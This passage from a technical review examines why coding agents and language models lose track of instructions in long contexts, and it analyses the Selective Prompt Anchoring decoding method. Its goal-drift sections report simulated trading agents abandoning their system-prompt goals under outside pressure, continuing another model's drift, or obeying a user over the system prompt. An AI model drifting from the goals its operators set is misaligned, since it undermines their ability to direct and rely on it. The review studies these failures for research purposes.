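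The final restatement puts every requirement at the end of the context, much like the bulleted list, on which GPT-4o scored 90.9%. The remaining 14-point gap must therefore come mainly from the earlier conversation, which is still in the context and includes the model's wrong attempts. Distance from the instruction can't explain the gap. Dilution might, because the earlier conversation takes some of the attention, but it is at least as plausible that the model copies from its wrong attempts.

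### Forgotten requirements and conflicting code

In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated forgotten requirements from other errors more directly. They gave six fairly old models 542 short Python tasks and followed each task with seven requests for changes, such as validating the input, adding a cache or turning the function into a class. After every turn they reran the original tests to see when a model broke something that had worked before. Between the first turn and the last, the average share of tests passed fell from 90.2% to 72.4% for GPT-4o and from 87.6% to 75.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

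Four of the researchers then labelled 384 failures by cause. They attributed 21.1% to context loss, where the model dropped an earlier constraint or kept only part of it. Conflicts between new and earlier code accounted for 55.7%. In the most common kind of conflict, new validation code rejected inputs that the original task allowed. In the remaining failures, the program had been wrong from the first turn or broke as the code grew.

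These labels describe the code, and a conflict may still result from too little attention to the original task. If the model had used the task's examples while writing the validation, it might not have written checks that reject them.

The timing of the losses is harder to explain by dilution. GPT-4o lost 14 points over the first two changes, which added validation and support for more types of input. Over the next four changes, its programs grew from 28 lines to 79 on average, but its score fell by only one more point. The type of request seems to have mattered more than the amount of text, although the two effects can't be fully separated because every task used the same order of changes.

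Repeating the earlier requests before each turn helped little. DeepSeek-V3's final score rose from 75.8% to 80.1%, but that run also happened to start 3.6 points higher, so the decline was almost the same. Rerunning the tests after each turn and allowing one retry helped much more. If the new code had broken something, the model tried again from the last working version. DeepSeek-V3 finished at 87.9% with this method. The comparison overstates the benefit, though, because the tests that triggered the retries also determined the final score.

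### Coding agents in 2026

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTAC-IFBench*, checked individual requirements throughout long agent sessions. Their benchmark contains 100 software projects, each of which an agent builds over 5 to 10 user turns. The agent must follow rules from the user's messages and from a policy file in the repository, on matters such as naming, file locations and when to run tests. A script or a judging agent checks about 13 rules per turn. All 11 models followed a smaller share of the rules in later turns, including these three:

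| Model | Rules followed, turns 1–2 | Rules followed, turns 9–10 | All rules followed, turns 1–2 | All rules followed, turns 9–10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0.0% |

The share of turns in which the model follows every rule collapses partly because the rules accumulate. Each turn can add or change up to two rules, and the earlier ones normally stay in force. A model that follows each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of 10 rules 11% of the time and all of 18 rules 2% of the time.

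The share of rules followed is a better measure, but it is still hard to compare across turns, because only the longer projects have a ninth or tenth turn, and by then more of the rules come from users' additions and changes. Agents had more trouble with rules that replaced earlier ones than with entirely new rules, probably because the old version was still in the context.

Agents followed rules in the policy file better than those in users' messages, even though the policy rules were there from the start and should be lost first if distance were the main problem. However, an agent can reopen the file, which brings the rules back to the end of its context. Some failures probably happened because the rule was hard to follow, not because the agent lost it. Agents almost always got file encodings right but did badly on numerical limits, such as lines of code or comment length, which are also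 difficult to meet in a single answer.

Ordinary tests would miss many departures from the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 followed only 78.6% of the rules while building projects that met 90.2% of the functional requirements.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations with a single constraint, which avoided the problem of a growing list. Accuracy still fell as the conversations got longer, by more than 11% in some cases, but these were general chats without coding.

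Other experiments found little or no loss. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) gave agents 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real software projects. The agents received each task either all at once or over up to seven turns, in which the user revealed details late, changed some of them, and switched to the task from related ones.

| Model | Whole task at once | Over several turns |
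| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 84% |
| GPT 5.5 | 86% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT 5.1 | 72% | 0% |

Each task is worth two percentage points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss amounts to one task and GPT 5.5's to three. GPT 5.1 scored zero after running out of tool calls, so its score is not evidence of total forgetting. It had 100 calls per turn and spent nearly all of them searching and reading files. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 had a limit of 200 calls, which may have helped them.

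GPT 5.5's score fell far more on school maths problems, from 99.0% to 80.5%. One possible reason is that a coding agent can reread the project and run its tests, while a model solving a maths problem has only the conversation. Tack and colleagues did not test this explanation. Models without a codebase do not always lose much accuracy, however. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn accuracy when answering questions from retrieved documents over several turns.

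## Testing whether attention dilution is the cause

Attention dilution is only one possible reason a coding agent stops following a rule late in its run. The explanations in the table imply that different conditions should make the failure more common.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should make it more common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dilution by length | The prompt's attention share becomes too small | More text of any ordinary kind |
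| Competition for attention | Text that resembles or contradicts the prompt draws attention away from it | Similar or contradictory text, even a little |
| Imitation | The model continues the pattern of its own earlier outputs | More outputs that show the pattern, even correct ones |
| Early errors | The model builds on its own mistakes | More mistakes in a history of the same length |
| Ambiguous goal | The instruction has more than one reasonable reading | Vaguer wording, at any length |
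| Task difficulty | The model can't reliably do what the instruction asks | Harder requirements, at any length |

The explanations overlap. Competition, like dilution, lowers the prompt's share of attention, but through a few high-scoring tokens instead of thousands of ordinary ones. Imitation probably works through attention too, because a model has to attend to its earlier answers to copy them. A useful experiment therefore changes the context's content while keeping its length fixed, or lengthens the context with text that isn't worth attending to.

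### Length without content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of context length. They split short problems in two and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the parts. For HumanEval, the model read a function's definition and description, then the filler, then the instruction to write the code.

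They also checked whether the models could still find the problem, by asking for it word for word. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without the filler. Its accuracy in answering them nevertheless fell by 24.2%. So the model could reach the prompt when asked to recite it, but used it less well when solving the problem. (This does not rule out dilution, since a model may attend to the prompt more strongly while copying it than while working on it.)

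The filler in this test was essays, which can distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with whitespace. Llama's HumanEval score fell by 19.4 points. When they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, the score fell by 50 points, from 57.3% to 7.3%. Dilution can't explain that result, because masked tokens take no attention from the prompt.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking itself makes the model less accurate. Masked tokens still count towards position, so masking leaves a gap of thousands of empty positions, which did not occur in training. To test this, Liu hid a fact in a long context (for example, that the secret code of the river is 4821) and asked for it at the end. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time when the rest of a 32,000-token context consisted of random numbers, random words or one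 repeated sentence. With the same filler masked, it was right only 48% to 54% of the time.

Whitespace seems to be harmful as well. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text filling a 4,096-token context, and 36.0% with whitespace as the filler. Two of the three fillers that Du and colleagues used are therefore poor tests of the effect of length. Their essay filler did hurt the small models badly. On a task that only required adding three numbers from a list of 50, Llama lost 59 of its 96 points within 7,000 tokens. Length alone may still impair reasoning, but that experiment can't separate its effect from distraction, and Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens.

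Larger models' scores fell much less. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on HumanEval and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8 (both models date from 2024). Gemini had lost 11 points with only 7,500 tokens, which a steady effect of length would not produce.

### Text that competes with the prompt

Liu then kept the length fixed and replaced the neutral filler with statements in the same form as the hidden fact. These gave secret codes for other nouns and sometimes for the river again. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

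In shorter contexts, almost all of the measured harm came from statements that gave the river a different code. At 2,048 tokens, one such statement cut the probability of the right answer to about a quarter of its value in a short context, and six or more cut it to about 3%. Statements about other nouns made little difference, although they looked just as similar.

On every trial, Liu also measured the share of attention the hidden fact received from eight heads that attended to it strongly in a short context. The logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in performance loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the context length explained 2% to 8%. The relationship had a threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance fell almost not at all until the fact's share dropped to about 0.35, and then it fell steeply. If the same is true of prompts, a model could lose much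 of its attention to the prompt without any visible effect.

This does not prove that lost attention causes errors, because the question has no single right answer once the context gives two codes for the river. A model that assigned the two codes equal probability would halve the probability of the one Liu counted as correct, and that alone accounts for about half of the loss from one conflicting statement on a logarithmic scale. Attention may be divided because the question is ambiguous. In contexts without a conflict, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, though there was little loss to explain. Liu calls the evidence predictive, not causal, because the experiment never changed the attention directly. The experiment also covered only one artificial task and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

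Coding agents in Wen and colleagues' benchmark had trouble when a new rule replaced an old one, which is a conflict of this kind. If competition is the cause, deleting the old version of a rule should help more than deleting the same amount of log output.

### A trading agent with two goals

Retrieval tests leave out the agent's own history, which may contain hundreds of earlier actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied the effect of this history by having four models from 2024 run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents three months, the agent receives new prices and uses tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks suit the goal in the system prompt, and others suit a competing goal, such as profit.

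Goal drift here means buying the wrong stocks, or failing to buy the right ones, more often than in a baseline run without outside pressure. If φ is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal, the score is

drift through action = φ(baseline run) − φ(test run)

with negative values counted as zero. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% in the test run scores 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, applies when the agent starts with the wrong stocks and ought to sell them. It subtracts the wrong stocks' share of the final portfolio in the baseline run from their share in the test run.

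In one setting, the agent received emails from unhappy investors and news stories that favoured the competing goal of reducing emissions, but was never told to change its goal. When the system prompt stated only that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Arike and colleagues then added a few sentences telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely, which nearly eliminated the drift. A few extra sentences hardly change the prompt's share of a long context, so much of the original drift probably came from an unclear goal.

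In a harder setting, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, notice when the fund reached a target, and then return to minimizing emissions. Even with the stronger prompt, agents drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

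### Replacing the history

A longer profit phase adds both text and examples of the agent buying profitable stocks. Arike and colleagues tried to separate their effects with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system.

One ablation replaced the entire profit phase with a single message of the same length, made of one repeated token. This kept the system prompt just as far from the agent's next decision but left no examples in the history to copy. Drift was much lower than with the real history and increased only slightly as the message grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction was the only exception.

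In another experiment, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced all the agent's answers, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random characters. An agent that copied its history would produce more noise, fail to call its tools, and get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of noise examples. The models that had drifted most with their real history also tended to drift most with noise, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers favour imitation over token distance as the main cause, but call the noise result "only suggestive evidence".

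The repeated-token test is good evidence against distance as the cause, but weaker evidence against dilution, because a repeated token may be easy to ignore. If a 1,000-token system prompt precedes 45,000 tokens of filler with equally high attention scores, the prompt gets 2% of the attention. If the filler's scores are lower by 5, which is within the average spread that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma, the prompt gets 77%. The repeated token could therefore have kept the distance the same while leaving most of the attention on the prompt, which a real trading history might not do. Liu's result also suggests this, since a repeated sentence did almost no harm even at 32,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues could not check the attention shares because all four models were closed.

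The noise test has a similar gap, because every added example also made the context longer, and random characters may attract more attention than a repeated token. A high score is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the agent stopped working properly, not that it took up the competing goal.

A third ablation swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it continued from GPT-4o mini's history, which it had never done after its own. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the quality of the history matters as well as its length. The large remaining gap between the two models must come from the models themselves.

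### Attention to the agent's own answers

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) measured attention, which Arike and colleagues could not do. It uses the term "conversational inertia" for a model's tendency to repeat the form of its previous answers when the situation calls for something new. The attention values are from the final layer, averaged over all heads, and the first three tokens are counted separately as attention sinks.

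As the context grew, attention to the agent's earlier answers rose steadily, while attention to the user's messages (which carry the results of the agent's actions) stayed about the same. The system prompt's share fell, though the main text doesn't give figures. If attention had been spread evenly across the context, answers and messages would have received shares proportional to their lengths. Instead, attention shifted towards the agent's own answers, so they seem to be the main thing drawing it away from the system prompt.

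The attention pattern within those answers also suggests copying. For example, the tenth token of a new answer tended to attend to tokens around the tenth position in earlier answers. This could be harmless, because agents often write every answer in the same format and need to look back to reproduce it. To test whether it matters, the researchers generated two actions for the same situation, one from the full history and one from only the recent part, and trained models to prefer the action based on the shorter history.

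In Qwen3-8B, the training reduced this position-matched attention by about 11% and raised the average score over eight simulated environments from 54.4 to 59.0 when the agent kept its full history. The same training did not improve Llama 3.1 8B with a full history (48.3 before and 47.9 after). Training also changes much more than attention, so even the gain in Qwen does not show that the attention pattern caused the failures. Trimming the history raised scores too, but it removes length, old answers and old mistakes together, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them.

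### Mistakes in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of mistakes and length more cleanly. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in that test, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

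Even a constant error rate would eventually ruin most long runs. But accuracy on individual turns also fell, and a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

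Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the context caused some of the decline. Three very large models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, stayed almost perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the fraction of wrong answers increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. The amount of text can't explain it, because a wrong total takes up about as much of the context as a right one.

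Unlike the other models, Qwen3 models set to reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in the context. Another possible explanation is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves less of the old work to copy. In the other models, removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning, but asking them to check their answers did not fully prevent it.

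The same task offers some evidence about long single-shot answers. When the user named many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each step required a word and its number from the prompt, so the prompt stayed usable throughout GPT-5's very long reasoning. Nobody measured attention in these runs, so the prompt's share of it may have stayed high or may have fallen without reducing accuracy.

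### Histories from another agent

By 2026, the original trading test had become too easy for most models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps despite pressure to care about emissions. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again.

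GPT-4o mini then ran the fund for 30 steps, and a newer model took over for the next 10. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking usually continued the drift and often made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally recognized the right goal but had trouble acting on it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

Qwen3-235B had kept to the goal with 30 steps of its own history in the context, so a long history was not enough to make it drift, and the bad example mattered more. But the newer model also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, which it had to sell before its score could return to zero. Some of the measured drift may be a failure to sell those stocks, which is closer to the problem of early errors than to imitation.

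Another test removed the earlier mistakes. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then edited the system prompt at the start of the context so that the goal became minimizing emissions. Nothing else announced the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. All the earlier actions had been right when the models took them, so a model that ignored the new goal was not copying errors. It either missed the edit or gave its own past behaviour more weight than the prompt. (The simulated emails also pushed against the new goal, which made switching harder.)

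Coding agents can encounter both situations, for example when a stronger model takes over a weaker one's unfinished work or a developer edits an instruction file halfway through a project. But the size of the effect depends on the task. In a similar experiment by Menon and colleagues, agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, and most models recovered from the inherited history. Qwen3-235B was the main exception.

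### Unclear instructions and conflicting values

Some apparent drift is confusion about what the instruction requires. Menon and colleagues found that agents often wrote that they were following the right goal but left money in the wrong stocks. The instruction to use their entire budget didn't make clear that this included the stocks they already held. Clarifying this made GPT-5-mini follow the goal consistently after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

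A model may also give the system prompt too little authority from the start. In another test, a user message immediately after the system prompt told the agent to pursue the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. The context was almost empty at that point, so neither length nor a bad history can explain this. When an agent breaks a rule at step 50, developers can check whether it would also break the rule at step 1 before attributing the failure to attention dilution.

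An instruction's content can also affect whether agents keep following it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but tended to resist pressure to abandon those values. Comments in the code were enough to create the pressure. If a lower attention share were the whole explanation, similar instructions on both sides of the conflict should have weakened by similar amounts. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception because it drifted away from privacy, and the researchers describe their causal analysis as limited.

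### Restoring attention to the prompt

All these experiments change the text, which affects other parts of the model's computation as well as attention. A direct test has to change the attention while keeping the text the same. Xiang's small-model experiments did this by raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, which made the prompt's influence inside the model fade more slowly.

Xiang also found that a mild boost that grew with the length of the text made models follow instructions better, but it also made text prediction slightly worse and tended to make them repeat the instruction. In conversations over several turns, it worked no better than a constant boost of the same average strength. If the errors came from the instruction's falling share of attention, the growing boost should have worked better because it offsets the fall. The result suggests that these models gave the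 instruction too little attention throughout. The gains from Selective Prompt Anchoring could also have come from correcting attention that was too low from the start, rather than attention that fell over time.

### A two-by-two test for a coding model

A single experiment that changed attention directly and compared neutral filler with a model's own code would separate most of the explanations. Liu varied only the filler, and Xiang changed attention without making that comparison.

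In the vowel-counting task, for example, the prompt asks for a module whose last function, `count_upper`, must raise a `TypeError` for anything that is not a string. The researcher puts about 20,000 tokens between this request and the start of `count_upper`. In one condition, these tokens are ordinary, unrelated text, left visible to the model. In the other, they are functions that the model wrote earlier, which are correct but have no type checks because nobody asked for any. The researcher measures the percentage of programs in which `count_upper` checks its input.

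The researcher runs each condition with normal attention and again with the prompt's attention share restored to its level in a short context. Let s₀ be a head's share in the short context and s its share in the long one. Adding

b = ln[ (s₀ / (1 − s₀)) · ((1 − s) / s) ]

to the attention scores of all the prompt's tokens before softmax restores the share exactly. If it has fallen from 60% to 30%, b is ln(1.5 × 2.33), or about 1.25. The correction has to proceed layer by layer, because changing one layer's output changes the scores in the next.

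In the table, "high" means that the model includes the type check about as often as a capable model would in a short context.

| Explanation | Short context | Neutral text | Neutral text, attention restored | Own code | Own code, attention restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilution by length | High | Low | High | Low | High |
| Competition for attention | High | High | High | Low | High |
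| Imitation | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| Early errors | High | High | High | High | High |
| Ambiguous goal | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Task difficulty | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Early errors have no effect here because the earlier code is correct. Repeating the own-code conditions with bugs inserted into the functions would test whether early errors cause the failure. If they do, the result should be low whether or not attention is restored. Rewording the request in the short context would show whether the problem is an ambiguous goal or a difficult task, since clearer wording should help only if the goal was ambiguous.

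Imitation is the hardest cause to isolate, because raising attention to the prompt leaves less for the old code and may weaken the model's habit of copying it. A control can test for this by placing a neutral passage as long as the prompt among the old functions and raising attention to that passage, instead of the prompt, to the same share. If the type check returns just as often, the model benefited from attending less to its old code and did not need to attend more to the prompt.

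The results would probably be mixed. Suppose the check appears in 90% of programs in the short context, 85% after neutral text of the same length as the model's own code, and 50% after that code. Suppose also that restoring attention raises the last figure to 65%. Length alone would then explain only 5 of the 40 points lost after the model's own code. Restoring attention would recover 15 points, and the remaining 25 would suggest imitation.

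## Anchoring the prompt by adjusting output scores

Selective Prompt Anchoring (SPA), Tian and Zhang's method, changes only the model's final logits, whereas restoring a head's attention share means editing the computation in every layer. SPA needs no training, but the user must be able to edit the model's input embeddings and read all its logits, which rules out most commercial models.

### The method step by step

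To produce each token, SPA does the following:

1. Take the anchored text, the part of the prompt whose influence the user wants to amplify. In the vowel-counting task this could be "uppercase vowels" or the whole task description.
2. Run the model on the full prompt and the code written so far.
3. Run it again with the anchored text masked, which means that a placeholder embedding (such as that of the padding token) replaces each anchored token's own.
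4. Combine the two sets of logits and pick the next token from the result.

```
full   = logits(prompt, code)
masked = logits(masked_prompt, code)
scores = omega * full + (1 - omega) * masked
code.append(argmax(scores))
```

The number ω is the anchoring strength. At 1 the output is unchanged, and at 0 the model ignores the anchored text. The effect of larger values is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

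scores = full + (ω − 1) · (full − masked)

The difference full − masked is how much the anchored text adds to each token's logit, given the code so far. Setting ω = 1.25 adds an extra quarter of that difference to each logit.

Suppose the model is about to write the string of vowels, and each candidate is a single token. The right candidate is `AEIOU`, and the wrong one is `aeiou`. A third candidate, `uppercase`, would be nonsense here, but the prompt makes it much more likely.

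| | `AEIOU` | `aeiou` | `uppercase` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked prompt (ω = 0) | 1.0 | 1.9 | −3.5 |
| Full prompt (ω = 1) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| ω = 1.125 | 2.125 | 2.125 | 1.0 |
| ω = 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 1.5 |
| ω = 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| ω = 1.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

With the full prompt, the wrong token scores 0.1 higher than the right one. The anchored text adds 1.0 to the right token's score and 0.2 to the wrong token's, so raising ω by 1 would improve the right token's relative score by 0.8. The right token therefore scores higher once ω exceeds 1 + 0.1/0.8, or 1.125.

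When ω is above 1.5, `uppercase` gets the highest score. A large ω can favor a token that is strongly connected to the prompt but wrong. This is probably part of the reason why Tian and Zhang found in every case that performance rises to a peak and then declines as ω increases. Related methods often add a plausibility constraint, which excludes tokens that have a very low probability under the unmodified model. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, tests four such methods with and without the constraint. It also compares the shifts in two competing tokens' logits, as in the example. The adjustment helps only if it raises the supported token's logit more than its competitor's.

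### Where the formula comes from

Tian and Zhang derive the formula from a Taylor expansion. Let F(ω) be the logits the model would produce if the anchored text's influence were ω times its normal size. Then F(1) is the full run and F(0) is the masked run. Near ω = 0,

F(ω) ≈ F(0) + ω·F′(0)

The slope F′(0) is unknown, so they estimate it from the two runs they have:

F′(0) ≈ (F(1) − F(0)) / (1 − 0)

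Substituting this gives F(0) + ω·(F(1) − F(0)), which is the same as ω·F(1) + (1 − ω)·F(0).

This is a straight line through two measured points, extended beyond the second. The slope estimate assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is small, but masking a whole task description is a large change. F is also defined only at those two points. According to a footnote in the paper, scaling the text's meaning by ω is not the same as multiplying its embeddings by ω. Without another definition, there is no true F(1.25) to check the approximation against.

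An appendix considers adding the second-order term, (ω²/2)·F″(0), with the estimate

F″(0) ≈ F(1) − 2F(0) + F(−1)

Nobody has run the model at ω = −1, so Tian and Zhang take F(−1) from the first-order formula, which makes it 2F(0) − F(1). Substituting that gives

F(1) − 2F(0) + 2F(0) − F(1) = 0

The term is zero for any model because a straight line has no curvature. Tian and Zhang observe that the answer remains a combination of F(0) and F(1) however many terms they keep, but this is only because they calculate the extra terms from the line. Estimating the actual curvature requires a third run of the model. For example, one could define ω = 0.5 as the embeddings halfway between the original and the mask, and estimate the curvature as 4·(F(1) − 2F(0.5) + F(0)).

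Tian and Zhang call SPA "mathematically proven" in their conclusion. The derivation motivates the formula, but only experiments can show whether extrapolating linearly past ω = 1 produces better code.

### The same formula in classifier-free guidance

Some of those experiments already existed. Classifier-free guidance began as a way to make image generators follow their prompts, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. They run the model with and without the prompt and score each candidate token by

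log P(token, no prompt) + γ · [log P(token, prompt) − log P(token, no prompt)]

This is SPA's formula with γ in place of ω. Using log probabilities instead of logits makes no difference, because within one run the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every token, and such a constant doesn't change the softmax output. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives the general form as z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where z⁺ and z⁻ are the two sets of logits. Setting α to ω − 1 gives SPA's formula.

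The methods differ in the run they use for contrast. Guidance normally drops the prompt, while SPA masks chosen tokens and keeps their positions. But Sanchez and colleagues also allow a "negative prompt", which can be any prompt the user wants to steer away from, including one with its key words masked. SPA is therefore a special case of their formula, with a useful way to construct the contrasting prompt. Tian and Zhang do not cite Sanchez and colleagues, and write that none of the earlier methods they review explored code generation.

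Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on HumanEval, using three sizes of CodeGen, a family of models from 2022. Pass@1 is the percentage of tasks that a single program solves, and Pass@100 is the percentage that at least one of 100 programs solves.

| γ | 350M, Pass@1 | 350M, Pass@100 | 2B, Pass@1 | 2B, Pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (no guidance) | 11.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% | 29.8% |
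| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 28.0% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% | 19.7% | 28.0% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% | 29.2% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 24.4% |

The table leaves out the 6B model because its published results are identical to the 2B model's in every cell, which is almost certainly a copying error. The duplicated results are still in the conference version of *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues, 2024).

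The best gains in Pass@1 are 0.8 and 1.4 points, or one or two tasks out of 164. Pass@100 falls at every guidance strength. Sanchez and colleagues interpret this as closer adherence to the prompt with slightly less variety. They also found that guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens, as lowering the sampling temperature does. A lower temperature without guidance might produce similar results, so it would be a useful control.

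Guidance had a clearer effect when the model had a single, easily checked instruction to follow. Sanchez and colleagues found that GPT-J, a 2021 model, wrote code in the requested programming language 73% of the time without guidance and 86% with it.

### Results with and without a test trigger

Tian and Zhang report much larger gains on whole programs. They tested six models from early 2024 or earlier: CodeGen 350M, CodeLlama 7B, StarCoder2 15B, and DeepSeek-Coder at 1.3B, 6.7B and 33B. The six main benchmarks were HumanEval, MBPP (427 short Python tasks), versions of those two with stricter tests, BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that use 139 libraries) and LiveCodeBench.

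The headline results come from a version of SPA with a trigger. The model first writes a program in the normal way, and SPA writes a new one only if the first fails its tests. An appendix reports the always-on version, which applies SPA to every task. These are the HumanEval scores:

| Model | Pass@1 without SPA | Always on | Triggered by a failed test | Always-on gain | Triggered gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
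| CodeGen 350M | 15.3% | 18.3% | 20.1% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.4% | 69.5% | 70.1% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6% | 83.2% | 88.5% | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 33.6% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 67.7% | 72.1% | 75.6% | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 81.7% | 84.7% | 86.2% | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The average gain is 4.7 points with SPA always on and 7.4 with the trigger. Gains are smaller on harder tasks, averaging 0.9 and 1.6 points on BigCodeBench, and 1.9 for the triggered version on LiveCodeBench. Tian and Zhang prefer relative improvements on these benchmarks, but CodeGen's 45% improvement on BigCodeBench is a rise from 1.1% to 1.6%. They sensibly explain the smaller gains by noting that SPA can help a model that overlooked part of the prompt, but not one that can't solve the task.

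In tests on other programming languages, the triggered version's average gains included 3.7 points in C++ and 6.5 in JavaScript. Some of these data look wrong. CodeLlama and StarCoder2 have identical scores without SPA in Java, JavaScript, C++ and Go, although StarCoder2 scores twice as high in Python.

The two versions differ because the trigger protects programs that already work. Tian and Zhang use the benchmark's own tests as the trigger, so a passing program never changes and the score cannot fall. The always-on version can also break programs, and comparing the two shows how often. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the trigger adds 12.9 points by fixing failed programs. Always-on SPA should fix the same ones, but it gains only 7.6, so it must break programs worth the other 5.3. That is roughly 21 tasks fixed and 9 broken. (The counts are approximate, because the published scores are averages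 over several tuning runs.)

McNemar's test suits this kind of comparison. It uses only the tasks where two versions disagree and calculates how often coin tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) applied it to Pass@1 scores for several prompts and found that apparent gains and losses could be due to chance. The largest of SPA's six HumanEval gains, a split of 21 to 9, has a p-value of about 0.04. The 33B model's split is about 7 to 2, with a p-value near 0.2. Even so, all six models improved with SPA always on, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

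### A plain retry as the control

The triggered version also has the advantage of a second attempt at every task the model failed, and some of those attempts would succeed without SPA. DeepSeek-V3 had the same advantage when Ma and colleagues let it retry after a failed test.

In a fair control, the unmodified model writes another program, without anchoring, when the first one fails. The retry has to use some random sampling, because greedy decoding would return the same program. SPA runs the model twice per token, so the same amount of computation would allow about two plain retries. SPA's contribution is its improvement over those retries.

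Tian and Zhang do not report this control, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of what the result might be. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate programs going at once, to produce ten programs per task without SPA. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval tasks that at least one of the ten programs solved, alongside the score for triggered SPA, which used at most two programs per task.

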